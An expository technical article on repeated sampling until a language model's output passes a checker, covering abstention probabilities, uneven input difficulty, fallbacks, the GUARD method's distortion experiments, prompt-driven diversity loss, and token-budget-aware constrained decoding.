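# Can repeated sampling guarantee that a language model's output meets a specification?

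## How a sampling loop works and what it can promise

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Applications often need the model's output to obey a rule, such as containing a certain word, parsing as JSON (a common text format for structured data), or compiling. Developers usually state the rule in the prompt, check the output with a separate program, and ask the model again if the check fails. Computer scientists studied such loops, called Las Vegas algorithms, long before large language models existed. Most of the guarantees for such a loop can be derived with a short probability calculation.

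### The model, the specification and the checker

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The system draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the draw produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, accordingly write the probability of a complete response s = t₁t₂…tₙ to a prompt x as a product:

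μ(s | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | x, t₁…tₙ₋₁)

A language model generally has more than one possible answer to a prompt, each with some probability. Adding "reply in JSON" to the prompt makes a JSON answer more likely, but usually not certain.

Temperature is a setting that adjusts the next-token probabilities before the system samples a token. At temperature 1, the system uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most probable tokens. At temperature 0, the system always picks the most probable token instead of sampling (greedy decoding).

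The specification is the requirement that the developer wants the output to satisfy. The checker is the program or model that accepts or rejects a candidate output, and it may not capture the specification. A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts an output that violates the specification, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects one that satisfies it. A sound checker makes no false acceptances, which is hard to achieve for some specifications. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. A sound checker for secure code must therefore reject some secure code, and any proof about "harmless" output is a proof about whatever substitute for harmlessness the checker computes.

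For a given input x, the acceptance rate p is the probability that one sampled output passes the checker, which is the sum of μ(s | x) over all texts s that the checker accepts. It depends on the model, the prompt, the temperature and the checker. The bounded loop samples and checks at most K times and returns the first accepted text. If all K candidates fail, it abstains by returning either no answer or a fixed safe message.

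Whether a sampling loop "works" can mean three different things. The first is whether it has a validity guarantee, meaning that it cannot return an output that violates the specification. The second is its delivery probability, which is the probability that it returns an accepted output at all. The third is which of the valid outputs it tends to return. Each depends on different assumptions, and much of the misplaced confidence in retries comes from confusing them.

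### Validity holds at any K

Suppose the checker is sound, meaning it accepts only texts that satisfy the specification, and the system abstains when every candidate fails. The loop then returns an answer only after the checker has accepted it, so every answer it returns satisfies the specification.

This argument does not depend on probability. It holds for any K, however capable the model is, and even if every attempt repeats the same mistake. The result is a formal guarantee, meaning that it can be proved from stated assumptions. One assumption is that the checker is sound, which weak checkers such as test suites often are not. The others are routine. The system must return exactly the text it checked, with no trimming or reformatting afterwards, and it must count a checker crash or timeout as a rejection.

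A sampling loop can guarantee validity without being useful. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and a loop that uses it never returns an invalid answer because it returns nothing. The loop's value to the user therefore also depends on how often it returns an answer.

### The chance of abstention

Take one input with acceptance rate p, and let the attempts be independent draws from the same distribution. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All K fail with probability

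(1 − p)^K

and the delivery probability is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.9, five attempts leave a one in 100,000 chance of abstention. With p = 0.5 they leave about 3%. To bring the chance of abstention down to δ, the developer needs K of at least ln δ / ln(1 − p).

If the loop has no limit, the number of attempts T is random. The probability that T exceeds u is the probability that the first u attempts all fail, so the expected number of attempts is

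E[T] = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

Setting K near this mean is a mistake because the loop will often abstain. With p = 0.01, the mean is 100 attempts, but a loop limited to 100 attempts abstains about 37% of the time, and a 99% chance of delivery takes 459 attempts. Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, call the mean run time "basically meaningless" when there is a hard time limit, and recommend using the probability of finishing within the limit instead. In their example, an algorithm's run time has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 seconds. Someone who knows only the mean has to allow 10,000 seconds to be sure of a 99% success rate. Someone who also knows the standard deviation needs to allow 1,100 seconds, and someone who knows that the run time follows an exponential distribution (the continuous counterpart of repeated independent tries) needs to allow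 only 460.

The same sums also give the distribution of the loop's outputs. The probability that the loop returns a text s that the checker accepts at attempt j is (1 − p)^(j−1) · μ(s | x). Summing over j = 1 to K gives μ(s | x) · [1 − (1 − p)^K] / p, and dividing by the delivery probability leaves μ(s | x)/p, which does not depend on K. So when the loop delivers, its output follows the model's own distribution restricted to accepted texts and rescaled to sum to one. If the checker accepts exactly the valid texts, this is the target distribution. False rejections don't make any returned text invalid, but they lower p and exclude some valid texts from the output.

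Because of the same cancellation, if the checker sometimes errs, the proportion of bad texts among the accepted ones does not depend on K either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* for a loop that stops after a fixed number of rejections. Allowing more retries makes the loop less likely to run out of attempts, but does not make the texts it accepts more reliable.

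### When attempts are not independent

The (1 − p)^K law assumes that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. This is true by construction when resampling from an unchanged prompt, and measurements support it. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used logs of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempting each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance alone would produce, with a run-to-run correlation of about 0.0007.

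Many real loops instead paste the rejected output and an error message into the prompt before the next try, so each attempt draws from a new distribution. This may help, but it may also anchor the model on its own mistake. The attempts need not be independent for success to be certain in the end. It is enough that, after every possible history of failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability at least some fixed p > 0. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) use the same condition in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*. The first u attempts then all fail with probability at most (1 − p)^u, which shrinks to zero as u grows, and the expected number of attempts is at most 1/p.

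The word "fixed" matters. Suppose that the success chances along a run of failures are 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, and so on. Every attempt has some chance of success, but the probability that all of them fail is

(3/4) · (8/9) · (15/16) · … = 1/2,

so half of all runs never end. A floor is a sufficient condition and slightly stronger than necessary. With chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, success does come eventually with probability one, though the expected number of attempts is infinite. In practice a developer who retries with feedback can secure a floor by making every third attempt, say, a fresh sample from the original prompt. If that prompt has acceptance rate p, the chance of abstention after 3m attempts is then at most (1 − p)^m, whatever the feedback does to the others.

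A developer with access to the model's probabilities can prove a lower bound on p for a given prompt. The BEAVER algorithm starts with the empty response and bounds of 0 and 1 on p. It repeatedly takes the most probable text it has not yet extended or classified. If the text is unfinished, the algorithm runs the model once to get the probabilities of all its one-token extensions. If the text is complete, the checker accepts or rejects it. At any point, the total probability of the accepted texts is a lower bound on p, and one minus the total probability of the rejected texts is an upper bound. The lower bound becomes positive once the checker accepts a single text. These bounds apply to one prompt at temperature 1. Without the model's probabilities, a developer has to estimate p from samples.

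Attempts are most dependent at temperature 0. In theory, every attempt then produces the same output, so p is either 0 or 1 and retrying doesn't help. In practice, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial interfaces give varying answers even at this setting, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the mechanism. Computer arithmetic rounds, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly affects the result. A server that processes requests in batches may use a different order depending on what else is in the batch. Two nearly tied tokens can then swap ranks, and the texts diverge from that point.

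How much variation this produces differs from case to case. According to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, researchers at the laboratory sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 distinct replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the much smaller Qwen3-8B, both by itself and in four kinds of batch. Only the output from the batch of eight differed from the solo run, starting at token 58. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the type or number of graphics processors also alters greedy outputs. This variation cannot replace sampling, because the user does not control it, it has no known minimum, and retries may well repeat a violation word for word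 if it occurs in an early sentence.

A fault outside the model can also make every attempt fail, even at high temperature. For example, a template bug may drop the rule from the prompt, a length limit may cut off every reply before its closing bracket, or a cache may keep returning the stored first answer. If such a fault is present with probability q, the loop abstains with probability at least q for any K.

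### Easy inputs, impossible inputs and the misleading average

The most common shared cause is the input. Developers tend to measure compliance as an average over many inputs and then put that average into the formula for a single input. Suppose a single attempt complies with probability p = 0.9 on 99% of inputs and p = 0 on the remaining 1%. The average compliance is then 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1%. If every input had p = 0.891, all five attempts would fail on 0.109^5 of inputs, or about 0.0015%. The actual share is 0.99 × 0.1^5 + 0.01, or about 1%.

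| Attempts allowed (K) | Unanswered, predicted from the average | Unanswered in fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1.19% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.0015% | 1.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000002% | 1.000% |

For a million inputs at K = 5, calculating from the average gives 15 abstentions, but the system produces about 10,010. The two columns agree at K = 1, so a test with one try per input cannot reveal this difference.

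The share of inputs left unanswered is the mean of (1 − p)^K over inputs. As K grows, the term goes to zero for an input with p > 0 and stays at 1 for an input with p = 0, so the mean falls towards the share of inputs with p = 0 and never below it. Bay and Yearick prove this limit, and also prove that using the mean p for every input never overestimates the share left unanswered. This is because (1 − p)^K is a convex function of p, so its mean over inputs is at least its value at the mean p (Jensen's inequality). For K of 2 or more, using the mean p therefore underestimates the share left unanswered unless all inputs have the same p.

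The chance p that a sample is acceptable can be exactly zero only if no acceptable text fits within the length limit or if the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, as greedy decoding does. Otherwise p is positive, because the model's next-token formula gives every token some probability. The difference between zero and a tiny p rarely matters, because if p is one in a billion, any loop that a company would pay for will almost certainly fail.

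Inputs usually range continuously from easy to impossible, so the share left unanswered falls slowly as attempts increase. If the chance p that one attempt succeeds is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across inputs, the mean chance that all K attempts fail, (1 − p)^K, is 1/(K + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9% of inputs unanswered, compared with 0.1% if every input had the average success rate of 0.5. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that, with a perfect checker, if the density of inputs near p = 0 behaves like p^(α−1), the unanswered share falls as a power law, K^(−α), even though the chance of failure on each input falls exponentially.

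In research on repeated sampling, "coverage" is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) modelled coverage as a function of the number of samples, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that coverage equals the average of the per-problem success rates at K attempts. Bay and Yearick reanalysed logs with 10,000 attempts per problem. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of problems per attempt on average. At that rate, the formula for a single input predicts that fewer than 2% of problems would remain unsolved after 13 attempts, but about 2% were still unsolved after 10,000.

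The mix of inputs also affects when to stop. If an input's success probability p is known, past failures don't change the next attempt's chance of success. In a mixed stream, we don't know which inputs are impossible, and each failure makes it more likely that the current one is. In the 99-to-1 example, one failure raises that probability from 1% to 9%, two raise it to 50% and three to 91%. A fourth attempt then succeeds only 8% of the time, so the money is probably better spent on a different prompt or a stronger model.

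### Running until success, and stopping early

Hoos and Stützle define a Las Vegas algorithm as one that returns only correct solutions and has a random run time. A sampling loop with a sound checker and no limit on attempts fits this definition. They sort these algorithms into three classes by whether they finish. A complete algorithm is guaranteed to solve every solvable instance within some finite time. An approximately complete one solves each solvable instance with a probability that approaches 1 as run time grows. They call the rest essentially incomplete.

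The unlimited loop is approximately complete on inputs where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. For these inputs, (1 − p)^K stays above zero for every finite K, so no finite number of attempts guarantees a valid answer. If a valid answer exists but the model never produces it, the loop is essentially incomplete and runs forever. In the 99-to-1 example, one input in a hundred never finishes, so the expected number of attempts over all inputs is infinite. A limit of five attempts reduces it to about 1.15.

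Capping the loop therefore guarantees that it stops within a fixed amount of work, but gives up any guarantee that it will eventually return an answer. Mackenzie and Suzuki give an example from outside language modeling, a protocol for dividing a cake among n people so that nobody prefers another's share. The protocol makes random trial divisions and checks each one exactly before accepting it. The uncapped version ends with probability one, and the expected number of questions it asks the participants is polynomial in n. The capped version takes a tolerance δ, stays within a fixed limit on every run, and returns a correct division with probability at least 1 − δ. Otherwise it reports failure rather than returning a wrong division.

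Their proof of the cap assumes only that, after any history, the expected number of further attempts is at most H. By Markov's inequality, the chance of needing more than 2H further attempts is at most one half. Each additional block of 2H attempts halves this bound, so the chance of needing more than r blocks is at most 2^(−r). For a sampling loop with floor p, H is 1/p, so ten blocks of 2/p attempts bring the chance of abstaining below one in a thousand. The exact formula gives a smaller budget when the attempts are independent, but the block argument also covers attempts that depend on each other.

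All this assumes that the system abstains at the cutoff. Many implementations instead return the last candidate, on the assumption that any answer is better than none. This makes the loop a Monte Carlo algorithm, which has a bounded run time but may return a wrong answer. If the checker accepts all valid texts and no others, the chance of an invalid output for a given input is (1 − p)^K. In the 99-to-1 example, the system gives one user in a hundred an invalid answer.

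### What a fallback must satisfy

Abstention leaves some users without an answer. A developer who wants to guarantee both validity and delivery needs a fallback, an output that the system returns after K rejections. The fallback must satisfy the specification for every input the system may receive, and the system must be able to produce it in bounded time without relying on chance. The developer must also have established its validity beforehand, by proof or with the sound checker, because no retries remain when the fallback is used. With such a fallback, the loop always returns a valid output after at most K attempts, even on inputs with p = 0.

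Whether a valid fallback exists depends on the specification. If a reply must contain the word "refund", a fixed sentence with that word will do. If the reply must name every person mentioned in an uploaded document, no fixed sentence can work, and the fallback has to be a program that extracts the names reliably. If no output can meet the specification for some input, the system should abstain in a form that the recipient cannot mistake for an answer. "Sorry, something went wrong" is a valid fallback only if the specification permits that message.

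The fallback guarantees a valid output but changes the distribution of outputs. For an input with acceptance rate p, the system returns a draw from the accepted texts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K and the fallback with probability (1 − p)^K. Users will hardly ever see the fallback when p is high, but they will see nothing else on inputs that the model cannot handle. A dashboard that counts only valid responses will still show 100%, because the fallback is itself valid.

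## Prompting for a constraint and rejecting violations: the GUARD experiments

A sampling loop with an exact checker returns valid texts in the same proportions as the model produces them. Stating the rule in the prompt changes the probabilities the model computes for every token, which makes valid outputs more common but also changes their relative proportions. Kim, Thonet and colleagues measured both effects in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024), presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They also tested GUARD, a method that raises the acceptance rate while keeping the valid outputs close to what the model would have written without the rule in its prompt.

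### The target distribution

Let a(y) be the probability that the base model, without the rule in its prompt, produces the text y. Let b(y) be 1 if y is valid and 0 if it is not. The target distribution is

g(y) = a(y) · b(y) / Z

where Z is the sum of a(y) · b(y) over all texts, which is the base model's acceptance rate. Suppose that a model can produce only four texts. It produces A with probability 0.01, B with 0.03, C with 0.46 and D with 0.50, and only A and B are valid. Then Z is 0.04, and g gives A a probability of 25% and B a probability of 75%.

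The distribution g contains only valid texts and keeps the base model's relative probabilities among them. Many other distributions also contain only valid texts, including one that returns the same valid sentence every time, but they don't keep those relative probabilities. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences satisfy the rule, the first is still 100 times as likely under g.

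Sampling from the base model until a text passes produces texts distributed exactly according to g. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no guaranteed limit on how many samples the loop may reject before one passes.

A loop can waste fewer attempts and still sample from g. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes an older method that avoids invalid outputs it has already seen. Once the four-text loop has rejected C, it can remove C and rescale the other probabilities. This raises the acceptance rate from 4% to 0.04/0.54, or about 7%, and keeps B three times as likely as A. A real model has far too many invalid texts to remove one at a time, so the paper's own method also rules out additional prefixes (beginnings of texts), which saves more attempts.

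### Why training alone gives no guarantee

Fine-tuning a model on valid texts, which means continuing its training on them, can make violations rare but not impossible, so a developer who needs a guarantee still needs the loop. The model turns its internal scores into next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, and the model can still produce any text that it could produce before fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues note that this also applies to PPO and DPO, two common methods for training models on human preferences.

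The argument is about whether a fine-tuned model can break the rule, not how often it does. The model might break it only once in a billion outputs, and a developer might accept that risk, but the developer would have to estimate the rate from data instead of proving that it is zero. Blocking forbidden tokens during generation makes the probability of a violation exactly zero, but the resulting distribution usually differs from g.

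Kim and colleagues prove (their Theorem 1) that, for some combinations of base model and rule, no efficient token-by-token model can match g, even if it can assign exact zeros, unless P = NP. A model is efficient in this sense if the time it needs to compute the next token's probabilities grows at most polynomially with the length of the text so far. All standard language models meet this condition. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists think is false.

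The proof uses logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions on variables that can be true or false, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true" and "x₁ is false or x₃ is false". Both conditions are met if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. A program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that quickly decides, for every such puzzle, whether a solution exists.

Suppose a base model can write any puzzle followed by any proposed solution, and a checker accepts the text only if the solution is correct. The texts with positive probability under g are then exactly the solvable puzzles followed by correct solutions. If an efficient token-by-token model matched g, anyone could feed it a puzzle and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the puzzle's tokens. The product would be positive if the puzzle had a solution and zero otherwise. This would quickly determine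 whether any puzzle has a solution, so P would equal NP.

A sampling loop avoids this obstacle because it checks complete texts. A token-by-token model writes the puzzle before the solution, so to match g it would have to determine in advance that a solution exists. The loop can discard the puzzle and the failed solution together, though it may have to do so many times.

Theorem 1 shows only that hard cases exist. If the rule just fixes how the text begins, the base model can continue from that beginning, and the result is exactly g. For rules about including or avoiding a single word, Kim and colleagues know of no exact method that works with neural models, but they have not proved that none exists. The theorem also does not rule out close approximations, which GUARD uses.

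### Distortion and cost

GUARD first builds a proposal a′, a model that approximates g, and then samples from a′ until the checker accepts a text. Let g′ be the distribution of the texts GUARD returns, which is a′ restricted to valid texts and rescaled. The choice of proposal determines how many attempts GUARD needs and how closely g′ resembles g, but it does not affect validity.

Kim and colleagues measure resemblance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute KL(g || a′), take a text's probability under g, divide it by the text's probability under a′, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of this number over texts drawn from g. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when a′ rarely produces texts that are common under g. Their Theorem 2 is

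KL(g || a′) = KL(g || g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′)

For a valid text y, g′(y) equals a′(y) divided by the acceptance rate, so log(g(y)/a′(y)) = log(g(y)/g′(y)) − log(acceptance rate). Averaging over g proves the equation. KL(g || g′) is the distortion among the returned texts, and −log(acceptance rate) reflects how many samples are needed to get a valid one. Neither term can be negative, so a proposal close to g has both little distortion and a high acceptance rate.

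Suppose adding the rule to the four-text model's prompt changes its probabilities to 0.72 for A, 0.08 for B, and 0.10 each for C and D. The table, which uses natural logarithms, compares this prompted model with the base model and with an ideal proposal that has the same acceptance rate but no distortion.

| Proposal | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Acceptance rate | Split between A and B | Distortion | Cost | Total |
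| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.01, 0.03, 0.46, 0.50 | 4% | 25/75 | 0 | 3.219 | 3.219 |
| Prompted model | 0.72, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 | 80% | 90/10 | 1.191 | 0.223 | 1.414 |
| Ideal proposal | 0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 80% | 25/75 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The prompt cuts the average number of attempts from 25 to 1.25. But B's share of the valid outputs falls from three quarters to a tenth, and allowing more attempts doesn't change that share. The total falls by more than half even though the distortion rises from zero, so a smaller total lowers only the maximum possible distortion, not necessarily the distortion itself.

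A developer who can read the probabilities of both models can undo the distortion by also rejecting some valid texts. In the example, the loop could accept B every time and A one time in 27. This restores the 25/75 split with an acceptance rate of 10.7%, more than twice the base model's. Kim and colleagues tried an approximate version of this, called quasi-rejection sampling, on a proposal with a distortion of about 2. Halving a simplified measure of the distortion took 1.36 times as much sampling, and reducing it to a tenth took almost 10 times as much. For the same two reductions, a method based on a random walk needed 10 and 50 times as much.

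### The two experiments

Kim and colleagues compared three ways to build the proposal. The simplest was to put the rule in the prompt. Another was supervised fine-tuning, in which they sampled from the base model, kept the valid texts and trained on those. This discards most of the samples when valid texts are rare.

Their preferred method, the distributional policy gradient (DPG), samples from the current proposal instead. It raises the probability of each valid sample with a strength proportional to g(y)/a′(y), so the update is strongest for texts whose probability under the proposal is lowest relative to g. As the proposal improves, more of its samples are valid and it learns faster. In the "warm start" version, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on valid outputs from the prompted model, then switched to DPG.

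In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, generated texts of 30 tokens at temperature 1 with no prompt. The checker accepted any text containing the string "amazing". The acceptance rate was 0.0023, or one text in 435. To see what g looks like, the researchers drew about a million samples and kept the roughly 2,300 that passed.

With 800,000 samples for training, warm-start DPG raised the acceptance rate to 0.416, almost 180 times the base rate, with a distortion of 0.633. Fine-tuning also raised acceptance, but the same budget yielded only about 1,800 valid texts to learn from, and progress stalled. For every fine-tuned model the researchers tested, some warm-start DPG model had both a higher acceptance rate and less distortion. Prompting gave a high acceptance rate without training, but the accepted texts were far from g.

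In the second experiment, GPT-2, an older and smaller model fine-tuned on short everyday stories, continued stories from two gloomy opening sentences. The checker accepted a continuation if a sentiment classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for positivity. GPT-2's continuations passed with probability 0.005, and GUARD raised this to 0.306, about 60 times as high. Prompting raised acceptance less than it had in the "amazing" experiment, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model.

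The GUARD experiments also measured how varied the accepted texts were, using two scores. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set of 100 with the other 99 and counts the runs of words they share. The second score is the average similarity in meaning between random pairs of texts, computed from a language model's numerical representation of each text. A lower value on either score means more variety.

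| Experiment and measure | Target g | DPG proposal | Prompting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Amazing": shared runs of two | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| "Amazing": shared runs of five | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| "Amazing": similarity of meaning | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Stories: shared runs of two | 0.744 | 0.753 | 0.827 |
| Stories: shared runs of five | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
| Stories: similarity of meaning | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

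DPG's texts stay close to the target on every measure, while prompted texts are more repetitive. The required word "amazing" also appears mostly near the start of prompted texts, but fairly evenly throughout texts from g and DPG. Kim and colleagues found the same early bias for "restaurant" and "world". Prompted stories likewise turned cheerful soon after the gloomy opening, while stories from g and DPG shifted less abruptly.

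For comparison, the GUARD experiments also tested a program that lets Gemma-2B write freely and forces "amazing" as the thirtieth token if the word hasn't appeared by then. This program produces a valid text on every run, so no attempts are rejected, but its divergence from g is 6.06. That is almost exactly −ln 0.0023, or 6.07, where 0.0023 is the acceptance rate of plain rejection sampling. The two values nearly match because texts that contain the word earlier are just as rare in the program's output as in Gemma-2B's, and the rest of the program's output is texts that end in "amazing".

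These results come from two small models and rather crude prompts, such as "Text examples with 'amazing'." Newer models follow instructions much better, so the size of the effect may be different for them. GUARD also has to be trained again for each new rule. In the first experiment, it saves about 432 attempts per returned text, so it must return roughly 1,850 texts to save as many samples as the 800,000 used in training. This doesn't count the compute used to update the model.

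Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD enforces only what the filter b tests, so it can return undesirable text if the filter misses the real requirement. In one of their own samples, for example, the classifier accepted a story about an uncle who falls ill and cannot afford health care, which ends "Best of luck! Ever!" The researchers suggest that GUARD could also stop a model from producing harmful content, even when users try to trick it. This would require a filter that recognises harmful content, which is much harder to build than a search for the word "amazing".

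### Adding a limit on attempts

GUARD as published keeps sampling until a text passes. The table shows how often the loop would abstain if it were limited to 10 or 100 attempts, with and without GUARD.

| Model | Acceptance rate | All 10 attempts fail | All 100 attempts fail | Attempts for 99.9% delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, "amazing" | 0.0023 | 98% | 79% | 3,000 |
| The same with GUARD | 0.416 | 0.5% | almost never | 13 |
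| GPT-2, happy endings | 0.005 | 95% | 61% | 1,379 |
| The same with GUARD | 0.306 | 2.6% | almost never | 19 |

The first experiment has only one input, the empty prompt, so its figures apply directly. The story experiment uses five openings. If some are harder than others, the true figure for ten attempts is above 2.6%.

Training can also raise the average acceptance rate while lowering it on hard inputs. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on GUARD, studied this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* with a seven-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs. They used the same kind of target as GUARD, the base model's outputs with the incorrect ones removed. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, was the checker. They trained the model on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others.

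GUARD's training minimises KL(g || a′), which is large if the proposal a′ gives little probability to some common kind of valid text. Kruszewski and colleagues show that standard reinforcement learning with a checker instead minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from a′ to a smoothed version of g. This penalises invalid texts heavily but hardly penalises a model for dropping some kinds of valid text.

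GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, made the model much more likely to prove a theorem on the first attempt. But with 16 attempts per theorem, the model from before this training proved more theorems. GRPO had made many medium theorems easy but left the model unable to prove many hard ones, since a hard theorem may have only an unusual proof. A training method weighted towards GUARD's direction solved the most theorems within 256 attempts, and only three theorems became unsolvable. It was less accurate than GRPO on the first attempt, so the better choice depends on how many attempts the loop allows.

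### Prompts and variety in newer models

Several later studies report that constraint prompts reduce variety. Most of them compare outputs written with and without a rule, which mixes two effects. The rule excludes some texts, and the prompt changes the relative frequencies of the rest. GUARD's comparison with g isolates the second effect.

In *Invent a Dataset* (2026), constraints such as length and format reduced the diversity of generated datasets by up to 22%. Every system tested lost some diversity except the one the paper promotes as its own. Part of that loss could occur because fewer outputs satisfy the constraints. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared ten prompts for inventing uses for an object, and the prompt that forbade titles and colons gave the least varied ideas. A narrower set of valid outputs is a less likely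 explanation for that result, because people can express nearly any idea without a colon.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested a rule that excludes no answer. It gave 44 models 31 short requests, such as "Name a tree", both in plain chat and with a request to reply in JSON. Any word fits into the JSON wrapper, so the rule favours no word over another. Yet when the models were asked for any word, "serendipity" rose from 41% of answers in plain chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of distinct words fell from 52 to 36. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 named cerulean in none of 20 plain chat samples and in all 20 JSON samples.

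Much of this change comes from different models giving more similar answers. Within a single model, the number of distinct answers per sample fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39 on average, and only six of the 44 models showed a clear shift. Parikh tried one wording for each format. A request for square brackets made the models' answers slightly less alike. Parikh expects the effect to matter for surveys, recommendations and brainstorming, where many answers are acceptable, but not for tasks such as data extraction, where only one is.

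Formatting affects what a chat model writes even when the prompt contains no rule. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with and without the chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Outputs were less varied with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. The same model therefore has a different g with the template than without it, and a developer who wants to preserve "the model's own distribution" has to choose between them.

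A constraint prompt can also make valid outputs worse. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven chat models to answer questions without using, for example, commas or the word "the". The models complied with most of these bans more than 90% of the time, but judges found their answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive. In a sample examined claim by claim, the constrained answers kept only half of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, showed no consistent loss.

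Sampling from g would not necessarily solve this problem. Under a ban on commas, g consists of the comma-free answers that the model writes anyway, and these are probably short, because every extra sentence is another chance to use a comma. Rewriting worked better. Three of the models kept 59% to 96% of the original length when they answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, compared with 13% to 52% when they had to obey it from the start. A loop can sample several rewrites of one free answer and check each, which preserves the validity guarantee.

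## Checking the text while it is being written

The loops described so far check a text only once it is complete. If a JSON reply goes wrong at its third token, the system still generates the rest before discarding it. Constrained decoding applies the rule at every token, so the model never writes the mistake. This requires control over token sampling, either directly or through a provider that offers the feature. It also requires a prefix checker, a program that decides whether an unfinished text can still become a valid one.

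### From a rule to a list of permitted tokens

Suppose a reply must have the form {"x": 47}, with any whole number in place of 47. The software first compiles this rule into a finite automaton, which is a set of states with labelled arrows between them. For example, one state stands for "nothing written yet" and another for "inside the number". Each character moves the automaton along the matching arrow from its current state, and a character with no matching arrow breaks the rule. A text is valid if it leaves the automaton in a state marked as accepting.

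Tokens often contain several characters, so the software runs each token in the vocabulary through the automaton to find out which ones are possible from each state. Generation then repeats these steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every next token.
2. The software looks up which tokens can still lead to a valid text from the current state.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
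4. It draws a token and moves the automaton to the next state.

Suppose the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.6, "7" 0.3 and "4" 0.1 after the colon. The software blocks "seven" and rescales the other probabilities to 0.75 for "7" and 0.25 for "4". The software permits the end marker only in an accepting state.

A finite automaton stores only its current state, so it cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. For programming languages and general JSON, developers use a context-free grammar, whose parser also tracks which brackets are still open.

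If the automaton or grammar expresses the rule correctly, every text that reaches the end marker is valid. This is a formal guarantee that requires only one attempt. Every unfinished text also has at least one valid continuation, but the model may reach the token limit before completing one.

### Running out of tokens

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) points out that existing constrained decoders ensure every prefix can be extended to a valid text but do not limit the length of the extension. A JSON list may contain other lists, so a model can keep opening square brackets without breaking this rule. If it reaches the token limit before closing them, the text does not parse. The system must count that text as a rejection, so even with constrained decoding it may have to retry or abstain.

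In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 1,000 requests by calling a function in JSON, using at most 128 tokens. With ordinary token blocking, 95.3% of the outputs satisfied the constraint when the model generated four texts in parallel, and 95.4% when it generated sixteen.

Their own method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, permits only tokens after which the model can still complete the text within the remaining token budget. Before generation starts, the software works backwards from the token limit. With no tokens left, only accepting states are safe. With one token left, a state is safe if some token leads from it to an accepting state. With two left, it is safe if some token leads to a state that is safe with one left, and so on. During generation, the software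 tracks the current state and blocks every token that leads to an unsafe one.

Suppose the model has written `{"x": 4` and has three tokens left. It may add another digit, because the closing brace and the end marker still fit. With two tokens left, it has to close the brace. All the function calls generated this way satisfied the constraint. Generation took 10% longer than without constraints, while ordinary blocking took 8% longer.

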